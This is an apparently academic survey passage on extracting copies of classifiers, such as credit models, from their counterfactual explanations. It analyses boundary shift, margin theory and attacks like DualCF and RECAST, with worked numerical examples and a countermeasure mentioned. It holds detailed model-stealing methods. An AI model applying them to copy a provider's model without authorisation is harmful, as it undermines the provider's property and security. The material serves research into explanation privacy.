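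Two smooth surfaces that touch in this way have the same tangent plane where they meet. We can describe each surface near $w$ by its height above a common base. The difference between the two heights is zero at $w$ and positive around it, so it has a minimum at $w$. Its slope there is therefore zero, which means the two surfaces have the same slope at $w$. The line from $x$ to $w$ is a radius of the ball, so it meets the ball's surface at a right angle, and therefore the boundary too.

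Every input inside the ball must have the same label as the query. In the running example, an attacker therefore learns from one counterfactual that the model refuses every point within 2.0 of the origin.

The right angle requires a Euclidean distance and a boundary that is smooth at $w$. The Manhattan counterfactual $(0,\,2.5)$ lies straight up from the query, and the line to it meets the boundary at a slant. Many neural networks have boundaries made of flat pieces joined at corners, where the boundary is not smooth.

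Limits on the features can also prevent the line from an input to its closest counterfactual from being perpendicular to the boundary. Suppose someone earning £20,000 with a debt of £2,000 applies to the earlier bank. The perpendicular line would lead to a negative debt, which is impossible, so the closest feasible counterfactual is an income of £25,000 and no debt. A confidence threshold can have the same effect when the boundary is curved, because the line is then perpendicular to the surface where the probability equals the threshold, and that surface may not be parallel to the boundary.

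### Counterfactuals that lie deeper

Providers often want a counterfactual to be more than close. They may want it to change few features, to resemble a real person, or to stay valid when the model changes. Dissanayake and Dutta compared six generators on HELOC, a dataset of people who applied for credit secured on their homes, and drew histograms of the probabilities that the target model gave to the counterfactuals:

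| Generator | What it aims for |
|---|---|
| Minimum cost, Euclidean distance | Closeness |
| Minimum cost, Manhattan distance | Few changed features |
| DiCE with four features held fixed | Changes a person can make |
| Nearest accepted record | Resemblance to real people |
| C-CHVAE, which uses an autoencoder | Resemblance to real people |
| ROAR | Validity after the model changes |

Only the first kept its counterfactuals close to a probability of 0.5. The other five often returned points with much higher probabilities, and Dissanayake and Dutta interpreted these points as lying further inside the favourable region. But the histograms show probabilities, not distances. If the target network was overconfident, a counterfactual with a probability of 0.95 might still have been close to the boundary.

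The reasons for the extra depth probably differ between generators. A truly closest counterfactual under the Manhattan distance would be on the boundary. So would the closest one with some features held fixed, because moving it back towards the query alters only the features it had already changed. In those two cases, the depth probably comes from how the software searches and when it stops. A generator that returns real records can choose only from existing ones, and the nearest accepted applicant may be well past the boundary.

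Robust counterfactuals are designed to lie farther past the decision boundary. Otto and colleagues define a robust counterfactual as a point that keeps its class under every change in a given set, such as every move of up to a distance $\rho$. With $\rho=0.5$, the robust counterfactual in the running example is $(1.5,\,2.0)$, which is 0.5 past the boundary and has a probability of 0.92. For this model, requiring $\rho=0.5$ is the same as setting a confidence threshold of 0.92.

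Other definitions concern changes to the model. *Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness Under Data Shift* (Meyer, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an applicant who raises their salary by the $5,000 the lender asked for, reapplies six months later and is refused because the lender has updated its model. The paper also works through a linear model with the boundary $x_1-x_2=2$ and an input at $(4,1)$, 0.71 from the boundary. If each of the model's three parameters may change by up to 2, the best robust counterfactual is $(0,0)$, 1.41 past the boundary. If the boundary is $x_1-x_2=1.5$ instead, no robust counterfactual exists.

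These are large changes for a model whose weights are 1 and −1, so realistic updates would probably require less distance from the boundary. Meyer and colleagues also cite evidence that extra distance does not always make counterfactuals more robust for deep networks, where consistent predictions for the points around the counterfactual matter more.

### Boundary distance and nearby data

In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) studied when a small change can flip a prediction and whether the result lands near real examples. They trained linear classifiers on embeddings, the lists of numbers that pretrained networks produce from images, text or both, using a separate classifier for each set of embeddings. They estimated each example's distance to the boundary by dividing the gap between the two highest class scores by the steepness of that gap.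 In the running example, this was 10 divided by 5, or 2.0. They measured local data support by the distance to the 20th-nearest example of the target class.

They then moved each embedding step by step towards the runner-up class, within a fixed radius, until the label changed or the steps ran out. On the MNIST handwritten digits, two networks differed by one percentage point in accuracy but by 65 points in how often the search succeeded. On film reviews with embeddings from the language model BERT, retraining only the linear classifier made the success rate vary by 33 points, while accuracy barely changed. Two models that look equally good to a provider can thus differ greatly in how many of their inputs have a counterfactual nearby.

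Distance to the boundary predicted success much better than accuracy or loss did, and adding local data support improved the predictions further. The search stopped at the first label change, so Gemou and colleagues did not measure how far past the boundary other generators go. They also worked with embeddings, and a changed embedding may not correspond to any real image or text.

Some of the flips ended in regions with few examples of the new class. Gemou and colleagues call these flips unsupported and consider them poor explanations, because they may not correspond to any plausible alternative. A generator limited to supported counterfactuals must skip such points even when they are the nearest across the boundary, which may be why the realistic counterfactuals in Dissanayake and Dutta's histograms often had probabilities well above 0.5.

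## How closeness to the boundary distorts the surrogate

Training tends to place the surrogate's boundary equally far from the training points on either side. Since counterfactuals lie near the target's boundary and queries can lie anywhere, the surrogate's boundary usually ends up too close to the queries. In *DualCF*, Wang and colleagues call this the decision boundary shift.

### The midpoint between a query and its counterfactual

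A classifier's margin is the distance between its boundary and the training points nearest to it. Suppose the attacker has one query and its closest counterfactual, and that training finds the boundary with the largest possible margin. Measure positions along the line from the query to the counterfactual, with the target's boundary at 0. The query is at $-D$ and the counterfactual at $\delta$. A surrogate boundary at position $b$ is $b+D$ from the query and $\delta-b$ from the counterfactual. The smaller of these distances is largest when they are equal, which gives

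$$b=-\frac{D-\delta}{2}.$$

The surrogate's boundary is therefore closer to the query than the target's boundary by $(D-\delta)/2$. If the target's boundary is straight and the distance is Euclidean, the two boundaries are parallel.

In the running example, with the boundary $3x_1+4x_2=10$ and a confidence threshold of 0.9, the query $(0,0)$ is 2.0 short of the boundary and its counterfactual is 0.44 past it. The shift is $(2.0-0.44)/2=0.78$, and the surrogate's boundary is

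$$3x_1+4x_2\approx 6.1.$$

The surrogate now approves every applicant for whom $3x_1+4x_2$ is between 6.1 and 10, and the target refuses all of them. For example, the target gives the applicant $(1,1)$, who scores 7, a 5% chance of approval, and it gives applicants who score close to 6.1 only 2%, so these are not borderline cases. The surrogate never refuses an applicant the target would approve. Someone who used it to decide whether to apply for a loan would therefore sometimes apply in vain, but would never miss a loan they could have had.

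The surrogate loses more fidelity when more applicants fall in the strip. If both features were spread evenly between 0 and 3, the strip would contain 29% of applicants, so the surrogate's fidelity would be 71%.

When the query is far from the boundary, a higher confidence threshold makes the shift smaller. At a threshold of 0.5 the shift would be 1.0, and at 0.99 it would be 0.54. If the query is closer to the boundary than the counterfactual is, $D-\delta$ is negative and the surrogate's boundary moves into the approved region instead.

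### Why training prefers the wrong line

The target model fits these two points worse than the misplaced surrogate does. Its loss on the counterfactual is 0.105, because it gives that point a probability of only 0.9, and its loss on the query is almost zero. If the boundary moves to the midpoint and the weight vector keeps the same length, the loss is about 0.002 on each point. The total falls from 0.105 to 0.0045, so training that started from a perfect copy of the target would move away from it.

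*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this for logistic regression, assuming that a linear boundary can separate the two classes perfectly and that there is no penalty on large weights. Gradient descent then keeps making the weights larger, because this always lowers the loss, and from any starting point the boundary approaches the one with the largest Euclidean margin.

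The logistic loss on a correctly classified point with a score of size $u$ is close to $e^{-u}$. As the weights grow, every loss shrinks, but the loss on the points nearest the boundary shrinks more slowly and becomes far larger than the loss on the others. Almost all of the gradient then comes from the nearest points, and training moves the boundary away from them until it is equally far from both classes.

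The boundary approaches this limit slowly. After $t$ steps, the error in its direction is usually proportional to $1/\log t$, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the error. The theorem also covers models without a constant term. Adding the constant as an extra feature, which is common, can move the limit away from the midpoint, although it makes no difference for the single query at $(0,0)$.

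### Where the argument weakens

The surrogates in the extraction studies are neural networks and do not meet most of these conditions. Soudry and colleagues could extend their theorem to neural networks only in special cases, such as when training changes a single layer and the activation units have stopped switching on and off.

The known results are weaker for whole networks. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, studied networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. Gradient descent with very small steps moves such a network towards a point that meets the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, but they show that this point may not even be a local maximum. This margin is also relative to the size of the network's weights, so it need not correspond to the distance between applicants and the boundary,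 which the midpoint calculation uses.

The choice of optimiser also affects the boundary. Wang and colleagues trained their surrogates with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, show that a linear classifier trained with Adam first comes close to maximising a margin that divides by the largest weight instead of the Euclidean length of the weights. It approaches the maximum Euclidean margin only much later. In the running example, a classifier that maximised the largest-weight margin, with its constant left free, would have the boundary $x_1+x_2\approx 1.71$. This line passes through the same midpoint but is tilted by about 8 degrees, so the shift remains.

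Fan and Szepesvári's result applies to training that uses all the data at every step. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) reports that Adam comes closer to the Euclidean solution when it uses one example at a time. The surrogates in *DualCF* were trained in batches of 32.

In deeper networks, there may be no single margin. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, study deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions. They prove that when Adam trains such a network with more than two layers at a constant learning rate, no single convex measure of weight size describes the solution it reaches for every dataset and starting point. Each run still satisfies the conditions for a margin of its own, but that margin depends on the path training took.

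A penalty on large weights may matter most in practice. Dissanayake and Dutta penalised the weights of their surrogates, and so did Aïvodji and colleagues. Soudry and colleagues note that a fixed penalty generally leads to something other than the maximum-margin solution. With short weights, distant points keep a noticeable share of the loss, so the boundary depends on all the queries and not only on the nearest. In the extreme case of a very strong penalty on the weights but not on the constant, and with classes of equal size, the boundary passes midway between the averages of the two classes. If the attacker trains only on refused queries and their counterfactuals, the shift becomes

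$$\frac{\bar D-\delta}{2},$$

where $\bar D$ is the average distance of the queries. This does not shrink as the number of queries grows.

The midpoint rule therefore predicts the direction of the shift better than its size. Networks and optimisers differ in how they divide the gap between the classes, but the target's boundary lies at one edge of that gap, where few training methods would put a boundary by default.

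### What more queries change

Suppose the target is linear and the attacker sends several queries, all of which it refuses. Every query is at least $D_{\min}$ short of the boundary, where $D_{\min}$ is the distance of the nearest one, and every counterfactual is exactly $\delta$ past it. The nearest query and its own counterfactual are $D_{\min}+\delta$ apart, so no boundary between them can have a margin of more than half that. The line parallel to the target's boundary and halfway between the two points achieves this margin, so it is the maximum-margin solution. The shift is

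$$\frac{D_{\min}-\delta}{2}.$$

The shift depends only on the rejected query nearest the boundary, as long as all accepted queries are at least $\delta$ past the boundary. If the attacker in the running example adds the query $(1,1)$, which is 0.6 from the boundary, the shift falls from 0.78 to 0.08.

The same formula explains why the surrogate's boundary is unstable. An attacker who happens to choose $(0,0)$ as the only query gets a line 0.78 from the true one, while an attacker who chooses $(1,1)$ gets a line 0.08 from it. With more queries, the nearest one is usually closer and its distance also varies less. Suppose that refused applicants' distances are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and that the threshold is 0.5:

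| Refused queries | Average shift | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

This picture is optimistic because a curved boundary needs a nearby query along each stretch, and the number of stretches grows quickly with the number of features. Some populations also have few people near the boundary, so more queries from them would hardly reduce $D_{\min}$. At a threshold above 0.5, $D_{\min}$ can eventually fall below $\delta$. The shift then changes direction, unless some accepted queries are also close to the boundary.

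The experiments in *DualCF* fit the general pattern. Wang and colleagues repeated each attack 100 times on each of their five datasets, with new random queries and initial weights each time. The differences in fidelity between attack methods shrank as the number of queries grew, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the surrogate having enough labels with every method. Their standard deviations include variation from the random initial weights, so these figures overstate the instability caused by the choice of queries.

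### Three sources of error

A surrogate can disagree with its target for reasons other than a shift, and a single fidelity score combines them all.

| Source of error | How it shows | When more queries help |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced boundary | Errors are mostly in one direction and remain after averaging over many runs | When some queries land near the boundary |
| Run-to-run variance | Attackers with the same budget get different boundaries | Usually |
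| Sparse coverage | Errors occur in regions with no training points nearby | When queries reach those regions |

Sparse coverage matters because a neural network can bend its boundary, or add another one, wherever it has no data. Counterfactuals do little to fill these gaps. The extra labelled point they add for each query is always near the target model's boundary, so the attacker learns nothing more about people who are very likely to be accepted or refused.

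Dissanayake and Dutta trained surrogates in the ordinary way on 400 queries with one-sided counterfactuals and repeated this 100 times. On the credit card data, the average fidelity for real people was 89%, with a spread of about 9 percentage points between runs. An attacker would therefore run a considerable risk of getting a much worse copy than average. The spread shrank as they added queries.

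They also measured fidelity on both real records and points drawn uniformly from the input space. On Adult, with 100 queries and a surrogate of the same design as the target, fidelity was 88% on real records but only 71% on uniform points. Sparse coverage is one likely cause, since the queries were also real records. But uniform points may also fall more often in the strip between the two boundaries, so coverage may not explain the whole gap. On HELOC, the home-equity credit data, fidelity was similar on real records (90%) and uniform points (92%).

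### One-sided and two-sided counterfactuals

One-sided counterfactuals are all on the approved side of the target's boundary, and each one pushes the surrogate's boundary towards the refused applicants. When the nearest refused queries are further from the target's boundary than the counterfactuals are, every surrogate is wrong in the same direction, so an attacker cannot remove the error by averaging several of them.

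Counterfactuals for accepted queries shift the surrogate's boundary in the opposite direction from counterfactuals for refused ones. Suppose the attacker in the running example adds the accepted query $(2.4,\,3.2)$, which is 2.0 past the boundary. Its counterfactual is $(0.94,\,1.25)$, which the target refuses. The two counterfactuals are now directly opposite each other across the true boundary, each 0.44 from it, so the maximum-margin line between them is exactly $3x_1+4x_2=10$.

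This query was a lucky choice because it lies on the same perpendicular as the first one. If the attacker had sent $(4,3)$ instead, its counterfactual would have been $(2.06,\,0.41)$, further along the boundary. Between the two counterfactuals, the maximum-margin line would then pass close to the true boundary, but it would cross that boundary at 48 degrees. It would approve $(0,1)$, which the target refuses, and refuse $(5,1)$, which the target approves.

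The pushes cancel only where counterfactuals from both sides land on the same stretch of boundary. For a linear target, a moderate number of queries should be enough for the pushes to cancel, since both sets of counterfactuals soon spread out along the line and overlap. For a curved boundary, some stretches may have counterfactuals from one side only. The surrogate's boundary would then shift one way in some places and the other way elsewhere, which can leave the total number of approvals about right while individual decisions are wrong.

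Dissanayake and Dutta trained ordinary surrogates with both kinds of counterfactual, though in separate experiments. These are the average fidelities on HELOC, in per cent, for surrogates of the same design as the target:

| Queries and counterfactuals | Real records | Uniform points |
|---|---|---|
| 100, one-sided | 90 | 92 |
| 100, two-sided | 94 | 91 |
| 200, one-sided | 91 | 94 |
| 200, two-sided | 96 | 93 |

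Two-sided counterfactuals produced better surrogates for real applicants, as the argument predicts, but no improvement on uniform points. Because the queries came from a balanced dataset, 100 of them would produce 200 training rows with two-sided counterfactuals and about 150 with one-sided ones. Some of the four- or five-point gain may be due to the extra rows.

### Seeing the shift

The most direct evidence for the shift comes from plots of datasets with only two features. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a pair of diagrams in which different random queries shift the surrogate's boundary to different places. Another diagram shows that adding queries moves the boundary back towards the true one. They also trained surrogates on a synthetic dataset using just three queries. The surrogate trained only on labels agreed least with the target. Adding the counterfactuals raised the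 agreement, but the distant queries still shifted the boundary visibly away from the target's.

These plots show that the shift can happen, but they use only three queries, and the midpoint argument implies a large error with so few. Dissanayake and Dutta's demonstration is a harder test because it uses 200 queries. They generated 1,000 points in the "two moons" pattern, two interlocking crescents that only a curved boundary can separate. The target network had four hidden layers, the surrogate had three, and the provider returned one-sided counterfactuals. The surrogate's boundary was still clearly in the wrong place, and a map of its errors showed many more than the map for a surrogate trained with a loss designed to correct the shift.

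With that many queries in two dimensions, the maximum-margin formula for a linear target would predict a very small shift. At least two things could explain why the shift was visible. The crescents may have an empty gap between them, which would leave even the nearest queries some way from the boundary. Training may also have been too short, or the penalty on the weights too strong, for the surrogate to come close to the maximum-margin solution. The demonstration is therefore stronger evidence for the boundary shift than for the midpoint explanation.

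Nobody can see the decision boundary on real data with ten features, so Dissanayake and Dutta plotted histograms of the probabilities that their surrogates gave to people in the HELOC data. Among the people whom the target placed in the unfavourable class, the ordinary surrogate gave a comparatively large number a probability above 0.5. One-sided counterfactuals should cause errors in this direction. The surrogate with the corrected loss made fewer of them.

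The histograms do not show how far the boundary moved, and an imbalance in the labels could have contributed to the shift. With one-sided counterfactuals and balanced queries, about two-thirds of the training rows have the favourable label. If the surrogate has a penalty on its weights, this majority could push the boundary towards the refused applicants. A stronger test would repeat the comparison with equal numbers of both labels and vary only the queries' distance from the boundary.

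### Why balanced classes do not prevent the shift

In their work on Wasserstein prototypes, Zhao and colleagues attribute the boundary shift to imbalanced datasets. If imbalance is the only cause, two-sided counterfactuals should prevent the shift, because they balance the classes.

In the running example, the surrogate's boundary is 0.78 out of place even though the training set is perfectly balanced, with one refusal and one approval. Dissanayake and Dutta point to a different imbalance, in which one class lies closer to the target model's boundary than the other. Having equal numbers of each class does not correct this.

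Unequal numbers also matter little to a maximum-margin classifier. If the attacker copied the query at $(0,0)$ ten times, the nearest point on each side would not change, so neither would the boundary. Giving one class more weight in the loss has the same effect as copying its points. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) concludes that the weights do not affect the maximum-margin classifier reached with an exponentially decaying loss. In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), both logistic regression and a neural network eventually converged to the maximum-margin boundary on linearly separable data, whatever the weights.

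Class sizes can still matter when the classes overlap, when training penalizes the model's weights, or when training stops early. The same 2025 study found that, on data a straight line could not separate, a weight ratio of 10 to 1 made logistic regression misclassify more of the class with the lower weight. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found that the effect of importance weights fades during training, but often only long after the network has classified every training example correctly. Test accuracy took up to 200 rounds of training to settle in some networks, and in one type an effect remained after 1,000. Dissanayake and Dutta trained their surrogates for 200 rounds with a penalty, so class sizes may well have influenced their results.

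Balanced training data seems to make extraction more reliable. Wang and colleagues repeated their attacks on a credit dataset using queries with five times as many "good" applicants as "bad" ones. The results of attacks that used only labels varied more than they had with balanced queries. Attacks that used two-sided counterfactuals were more stable, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the balanced classes in the surrogate's training data.

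## Correcting the training set: counterfactuals of counterfactuals and resampling

The surrogate's boundary ends up in the wrong place because queries and counterfactuals lie at different distances from the target's boundary. In *DualCF*, Wang and colleagues remove this difference by replacing each query with a point that has the same label but lies about as close to the boundary as the counterfactual. They get this point by sending the counterfactual back to the provider as a new query. The provider returns the counterfactual of the counterfactual, or second-order counterfactual, which lies on the original query's side of the boundary.

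### The procedure

For each starting query $x$, the attacker takes three steps:

1. Send $x$ to the provider and receive its counterfactual $c$.
2. Send $c$ to the provider and receive its counterfactual $c'$.
3. Add $c$ and $c'$ to the training set with the target's labels, and leave $x$ out.

The attacker then trains a network on all the pairs with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The only change to training is that both members of a pair go into the same batch, the group of rows used in one training step.

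In the running example, with the boundary $3x_1+4x_2=10$ and a threshold of 0.9, the query $(0,0)$ has the counterfactual $(1.46,\,1.95)$. Querying that counterfactual returns $(0.94,\,1.25)$, the same opposite point that the accepted query $(2.4,\,3.2)$ produced earlier by luck. The maximum-margin line between the two counterfactuals is therefore again the target's own boundary. With DualCF, every starting query produces its own opposite point.

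A variant called DualCFX also keeps the starting query. The methods differ in how many calls they make and how many training rows they get:

| Method | Calls per starting query | Training rows | Rows from a refused query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and counterfactuals | 1 | 2 | 1 refusal, 1 approval |
| DualCF | 2 | 2 | 1 refusal, 1 approval |
| DualCFX | 2 | 3 | 2 refusals, 1 approval |

If the bank refuses 760 of 1,000 starting queries, DualCF produces 1,000 rows of each class. DualCFX produces 1,760 refusals and 1,240 approvals.

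### Why one pair is enough for a linear target

Wang and colleagues prove that a single pair reveals the whole boundary of a linear model. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, and let $x_0$ be the point where the perpendicular from a refused query $x$ meets the boundary. With a confidence threshold of $\varepsilon$, the counterfactual must reach a score of $k=\log(\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon))$. The shortest route to that score runs along $\theta$ and passes through $x_0$, so

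$$c=x_0+a\theta,\qquad a=\frac{k}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}.$$

The second call starts at $c$ and must reach a score of $-k$. The points with that score form a line parallel to the boundary, so the shortest route goes straight back along the same perpendicular:

$$c'=x_0-a\theta.$$

Adding the two equations gives $x_0=(c+c')/2$, and subtracting them gives $c-c'=2a\theta$. The midpoint of the pair is therefore on the boundary, and the difference between the two points is at right angles to it. The boundary consists of every point $u$ for which

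$$(c-c')\cdot\Big(u-\frac{c+c'}{2}\Big)=0.$$

In the example, the midpoint is $(1.2,\,1.6)$, which satisfies $3x_1+4x_2=10$. The difference is about $(0.53,\,0.70)$, which is in the ratio 3 to 4.

The attacker can now predict every label but not the probabilities, because the pair does not determine the length of $\theta$. An attacker who knows the threshold can calculate that length. The two points are $2k/\lVert\theta\rVert$ apart, so the length is $4.39/0.88$, or 5, which gives the weights 3 and 4 and the constant −10.

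The query and its first counterfactual give the direction of the boundary, but a second call is needed to find how far past it the counterfactual lies. At a threshold of exactly 0.5 that distance is zero, so one exact counterfactual is enough. A third call would not help with a linear target, because the counterfactual of $c'$ is $c$ again.

The proof calculates the boundary directly, without training, but a trained linear surrogate should come close to the same answer. The maximum-margin line bisects the pair, and the averages of the two classes are also equally far from the target's boundary, so even a very strong penalty on the weights would not shift the surrogate's boundary. DualCFX only partly prevents this shift. If all the attacker's queries were refused and the classes were weighted equally, a very strong penalty would still cause half the shift that occurs without second-order counterfactuals.

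### Unequal thresholds and other distances

The midpoint is on the boundary only if the provider uses the same threshold in both directions. If the generator requires a probability of 0.9 for an approval but 0.6 for a refusal, the counterfactual is 0.44 past the boundary and the second-order counterfactual is 0.08 short of it. The surrogate's boundary then moves 0.18 into the approved region, so it refuses people whose probability of approval under the target is as high as 71%. This error doesn't depend on the starting query's distance from the boundary, whereas the error without the second call grows with that distance.

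The proof also requires the counterfactuals to be optimal under the Euclidean distance. Under the Manhattan distance, the generator changes only the second feature of $(0,0)$. The counterfactual is $(0,\,3.05)$ and the second-order counterfactual is $(0,\,1.95)$. Their midpoint, $(0,\,2.5)$, is still on the true boundary, but the maximum-margin line between them is horizontal, about 37 degrees from the target's boundary. The surrogate would refuse $(3,1)$, which the target approves with a score of 3.

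Another pair can correct the tilt. The query $(2,0)$ produces $(2,\,1.55)$ and $(2,\,0.45)$, and the maximum-margin line for all four points is exactly $3x_1+4x_2=10$. With more features, the attacker needs more pairs, because it takes $d$ points to determine a flat boundary in $d$ dimensions.

This may explain a result in *DualCF*. Wang and colleagues generated counterfactuals under the Euclidean distance, the Manhattan distance, and a Manhattan distance scaled by each feature's median absolute deviation. The choice hardly mattered on the two synthetic datasets, which have two features each. On the three real datasets, which have at least ten, the Euclidean distance gave better copies with few queries. Wang and colleagues suspect that counterfactuals that change few features are poorly suited to high-dimensional inputs. The paper swaps the formulas for the Euclidean and Manhattan distances,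 but their explanation fits the names rather than the formulas.

### The experiments

Wang and colleagues tested DualCF on five datasets. For the two synthetic ones, they drew points uniformly from a square and separated them with a straight line in one and an S-shaped curve in the other. Give Me Some Credit records whether borrowers ran into financial distress within two years. Only 10,026 of its 150,000 borrowers are "bad", so Wang and colleagues kept all of these and an equal number of "good" ones. From HELOC they kept the ten most important features. The Boston housing data has 506 records, and the task is to predict whether a house price is above the median.

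Half of each dataset was used to train the target model, a quarter to supply the queries and a quarter to measure fidelity. The targets and surrogates were small neural networks of the same design, with different initial weights and training data. DiCE generated one counterfactual per call. The comparison included the method of Aïvodji and colleagues, which trains on queries and first counterfactuals, and two methods that use only labels. One label-only method chose its queries at random, and the other chose queries far apart from one another.

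DualCF and DualCFX had the highest average fidelity over the 100 runs on all five datasets when queries were few, but the gap between the methods narrowed with more queries. Their results also generally varied less from run to run, as expected if both training points lie near the boundary wherever the starting query is. In the demonstration with three starting queries, the DualCF surrogate also agreed most closely with the target.

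DualCFX did slightly better than DualCF, and Wang and colleagues recommend it as the default. They attribute the difference to its additional training data. The position of the extra points may matter too, because DualCF gives the surrogate no examples away from the boundary.

DualCFX makes two calls to the provider for each starting query, so an attacker who pays per call could send 200 ordinary queries for the price of 100 DualCFX starting queries. Dissanayake and Dutta's tests of DualCFX allow a comparison at the same number of calls. On HELOC, with a surrogate of the same design as the target, 100 starting queries with DualCFX gave 97% fidelity on real records and 98% on uniform points, while 200 ordinary queries with only their first counterfactuals gave 96% and 93%. When the surrogate had an extra layer, DualCFX did worse on real records, with 91% against 95%. The advantage per call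 is therefore smaller than the advantage per starting query, and it is not reliable.

Wang and colleagues had found that fidelity barely changed when they halved the number of nodes in the surrogate's last hidden layer, increased it by half, or added another layer. Their surrogates were similar in size to Dissanayake and Dutta's, so the harm from an extra layer may depend on the target or the training settings.

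### Imbalanced queries and paired batches

DualCF's training set has equal class counts even when the queries are imbalanced, because each starting query adds one row of each class. This is consistent with the steadier results of counterfactual-based attacks on the imbalanced credit data. A skewed set of queries can still leave few pairs along parts of a curved boundary.

Wang and colleagues also compared training with each pair kept in one batch against training on shuffled rows, and found that keeping the pairs together gave better surrogates. A shuffled batch may contain 20 approvals and 12 refusals, mostly from different stretches of the boundary, so that training step pushes the surrogate's boundary to one side. When the pairs stay together, the pushes on each stretch largely cancel within the step.

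Each batch held 32 rows, so with 16 or fewer starting queries, all the DualCF rows fit into one batch and shuffling makes no difference. Any advantage at those budgets must come from the points themselves. Shuffling leaves the total loss unchanged, so its effect comes from the path training takes and might shrink with longer training or smaller steps.

### Where DualCF cannot be used or may fail

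DualCF requires two-sided counterfactuals, meaning that the provider must explain both approvals and refusals. If the provider explains only refusals, a refused query produces a counterfactual that the target model approves, and the provider will not explain that approval. An approved query produces no counterfactual. The attacker therefore cannot pair any counterfactual with its own counterfactual. Wang and colleagues list restricting explanations to one direction as a possible countermeasure.

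The attacker also needs to be able to query the target model. People who pool their old loan decisions have their own records and the counterfactuals they received, but not the counterfactuals of those counterfactuals. To get these from a real lender, someone would have to submit applications for fictitious people.

Wang and colleagues leave the proof for nonlinear models as an unsolved problem. Part of the difficulty is that equal probabilities need not mean equal distances. Suppose the score $z$ rises by 5 for each unit of distance on the refused side of the boundary but by 10 on the approved side. At a threshold of 0.9, the counterfactual is 0.22 past the boundary and the second-order counterfactual is 0.44 short of it, so their midpoint is 0.11 inside the refused region.

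The second call may also cross a different part of the boundary. If the approved region is a thin strip, the shortest way out from the counterfactual can be through the far side. The pair then marks the far boundary, and the training set has no refused point on the near side unless the attacker keeps the starting query.

The proof fits tree models even less well, because each split tests one feature and the boundary is therefore made of steps. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) tested DualCF on decision trees and random forests. They generated approximate counterfactuals with DiCE and exact closest ones with OCEAN. The approximate counterfactuals usually gave better copies, both for DualCF and for training on queries and first counterfactuals. Khouna and colleagues think this is because approximate counterfactuals are more varied and don't all lie next to a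 boundary. A pair of exact counterfactuals on either side of a split locates that split precisely but gives the surrogate little information about the rest of the tree.

DualCF also had no advantage once queries were plentiful. With 3,000 queries and DiCE's counterfactuals, its copies of random forests trained on COMPAS reached 98 to 99% fidelity on test records, while copies trained on the queries and their first counterfactuals reached 100%. This version of COMPAS has only five features, which made the forests easy to copy with either method.

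### Counting a counterfactual towards both classes

In *RECAST*, Zhao and colleagues correct the bias without a second call. They assume that the attacker has a fixed set of labelled inputs from both classes, and counterfactuals only for the refused inputs. Ordinary training would count each counterfactual as a full approval, whereas RECAST counts it partly towards each class.

RECAST represents each class by a prototype, a cloud of 50 points, and gives a new input the label of the nearer cloud. It places the cloud $Q_c$ for class $c$ between that class's own inputs, $P_c$, and the counterfactuals, $P_{\mathrm{cf}}$, by minimising

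$$(1-\lambda_c)\,W^2(Q_c,P_c)+\lambda_c\,W^2(Q_c,P_{\mathrm{cf}}).$$

Here $W$ is the 2-Wasserstein distance. To compute it, one matches the points of one cloud to those of the other so that the average squared distance between matched points is as small as possible, and takes the square root. The weight $\lambda_c$ sets how strongly the counterfactuals attract the cloud:

$$\lambda_c=\frac{B}{A+2B},\qquad A=W^2(P_{\mathrm{cf}},P_c),\qquad B=W^2(P_{\mathrm{cf}},P_{\text{other}}).$$

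If the counterfactuals are equally far from both classes, their weight is one third for each. As they approach one class, their weight for the other falls towards zero.

Suppose the attacker in the running example has the refused query $(0,0)$, its counterfactual and the accepted query $(2.4,\,3.2)$. Each cloud is then a single point, and each prototype is a weighted average of that class's query and the counterfactual. The counterfactual's weight is 0.23 for the refused class and 0.42 for the approved class. The prototypes lie 1.45 short of the target's boundary and 1.35 past it, so the surrogate's boundary is only 0.05 from the target's. If the counterfactual counted as a full approval, a maximum-margin boundary would be 0.78 from the target's.

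The example favours RECAST because the two queries are equally far from the boundary. If the accepted query were $(3.6,\,4.8)$, 4.0 past the boundary, RECAST would put its boundary 1.06 too far into the approved region. Sharing the counterfactuals reduces their influence on the boundary, but the result still depends heavily on the average position of each class.

The classification rule also limits which boundaries RECAST can copy. The squared Wasserstein distance from a single input to a cloud is the squared distance to the cloud's mean plus a constant for the cloud's spread. When the rule compares the distances to two clouds, the squared terms in the input cancel, so the surrogate's boundary is always flat in the features the attacker uses. This probably helps when data is scarce, because a flat boundary has little flexibility to overfit, but RECAST can't reproduce a curved boundary however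 much data it has.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method with 100 inputs from each class and averaged ten runs. The table compares its fidelity, in per cent, with that of surrogates trained on counterfactuals treated as ordinary approvals. The fourth dataset concerns house values in California.

| Dataset | Neural network target: ordinary | Neural network target: RECAST | Logistic regression target: ordinary | Logistic regression target: RECAST |
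|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.1 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 91.3 |
| COMPAS | 41.5 | 85.5 | 54.3 | 82.1 |
| HELOC | 42.7 | 69.6 | 55.1 | 79.8 |
| California housing | 45.9 | 71.2 | 47.7 | 78.9 |

The ordinary surrogates did surprisingly badly. Several agreed with the target on fewer than half the inputs, whereas Dissanayake and Dutta had reached 90% on HELOC and 93% on COMPAS with the same method and 100 queries. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to a stricter assumption that the attacker does not know how the target scales and encodes its features. The large gaps in the table therefore probably reflect a weak baseline as well as RECAST's merits.

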